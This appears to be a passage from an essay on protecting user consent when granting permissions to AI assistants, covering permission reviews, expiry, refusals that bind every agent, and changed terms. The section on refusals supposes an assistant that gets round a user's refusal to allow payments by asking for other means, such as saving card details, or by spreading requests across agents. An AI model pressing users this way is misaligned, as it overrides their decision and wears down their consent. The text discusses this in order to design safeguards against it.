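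The closest evidence is a small field study from 2015, *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, by Hazim Almuhimedi and colleagues. They gave 23 Android users a tool for managing app permissions, and a week later began sending them messages about how often apps were collecting their data. The messages led 95% of them to review their permissions again and 58% to restrict some further, even though they had already had the tool for a week.

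That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that went without the messages. It also gave people new and sometimes startling information, which a routine review might not. Claude Code's users approve prompts readily, so many people would probably click "Yes" without reading the list. As with new terms, the operating system should present the review, since the assistant has an interest in the answer.

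To measure whether a review works, a developer would need something like a control rate, which it could estimate by asking some new users for the whole set of permissions at once and comparing their answers with those of existing users at review. If 30% of new users agreed and 90% of existing users did, asking in steps might explain the difference, but existing users have also seen how well the assistant works, and those who disliked it have left. A better experiment would randomly assign new users to reach the same permissions in one step or in ten, give everyone the same experience of the assistant, and then hold the review.

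### Permissions that expire

Under an expiry rule, a permission ends after a fixed time unless the user renews it. This differs from a review mainly when the user does nothing. If ignoring a review leaves every permission in place, the review protects only users who respond, whereas expiry protects those who have forgotten what they granted.

Phones already limit how long some permissions last. Since version 11, Android has removed sensitive permissions from most apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months, and Google later extended this to phones running older versions. Users can turn the feature off for individual apps. Android phones and iPhones also let users grant some permissions, such as location access, for a single use.

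Automatic removal suits an app that someone tried once and forgot, but it would do nothing about the email assistant, which its user opens every day. Its use on many phones shows that it is practical, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether it changes what people eventually allow, or whether they just grant everything again when they next open the app.

Renewals also bring back the frequent requests that caps were meant to prevent. An assistant with 20 permissions that each expire after 90 days will send its user about 81 renewal requests a year. In 2024, a test version of Apple's Mac software made people confirm every week that certain apps could still record their screens. After complaints, Apple changed the interval to a month.

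If all 20 permissions expired on the same day, the user could review and renew them on one screen every 90 days. Each permission would again need its own switch, set to off by default. But by then the user may depend on the assistant, and if the permissions expire during a busy week, the user will be under pressure to renew everything. A few days' notice would reduce that pressure.

### One refusal for every agent

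The overlap test blocks a new request if it would allow part of what the user has just refused. An assistant could still get round the test by asking for another means to the same end. For example, after the user refuses to let it make payments, it could ask to save their card details with a shop or to fill in checkout forms. A refusal that covered the purpose of the original request would block these requests too. It would also stop other agents from repeating the request, so it addresses persistence, door-in-the-face and the division of requests among agents.

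Purposes are harder to compare than permissions. "Household administration" could cover half of what an assistant does, so a broad reading of one refusal might make the assistant useless. The user could choose between refusing this request and refusing anything to do with payments, though many would choose without much thought. Users should also be able to reopen the subject themselves, as a suspect can with the police.

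It is also difficult to decide which agents count as working together. The legal rules contain two tests. Merger control adds up the sales of companies under common control, which can mean owning more than half of a company, holding more than half of the votes or having the right to manage it. The rules on cash and forestry cover anyone who acts on another's behalf. Ownership does not always settle the question. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) addresses when separately incorporated businesses count as one. An earlier ruling concerned someone who owned three companies and regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses.

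Agents from unrelated companies may pass both tests while sharing everything they know about the user. A third test could cover them by requiring an agent that receives another's record of the user's answers to honour the refusals in it. This would discourage companies from sharing only the answers that help them. It would also require them to share more information about refusals, which some users would dislike. The experiments in which the asker changes support counting some agents together, at least for foot-in-the-door requests, but nobody seems to have tested a refusal that applies this broadly.

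### New terms and the old yes

The last design targets the low-ball. When a change of terms counts as a new request, the user's earlier yes doesn't cover the new terms, and silence counts as a refusal. A developer therefore gains nothing by putting the new terms in a notice.

A user may feel just as bound by the old agreement even after it is voided. The new request should therefore set out the full terms as if for a new customer, without phrases such as "continue" or "keep your current plan" that remind people they have already said yes.

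Under a strict version, every change would end the old permission at once, so the user couldn't refuse without losing the assistant. It would be better to void only the agreement to the new terms and require the developer to honour the old ones for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. The developer would then have to run two versions of the service, which sometimes won't be possible, for example when a security flaw makes the old version unsafe.

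Low-ball experiments have rarely let people keep the original deal, so they can't show how much that option would help. A simple test would change the terms for two randomly chosen groups of users, let only one group keep the old terms for 90 days, and compare how many in each group accept the new ones.
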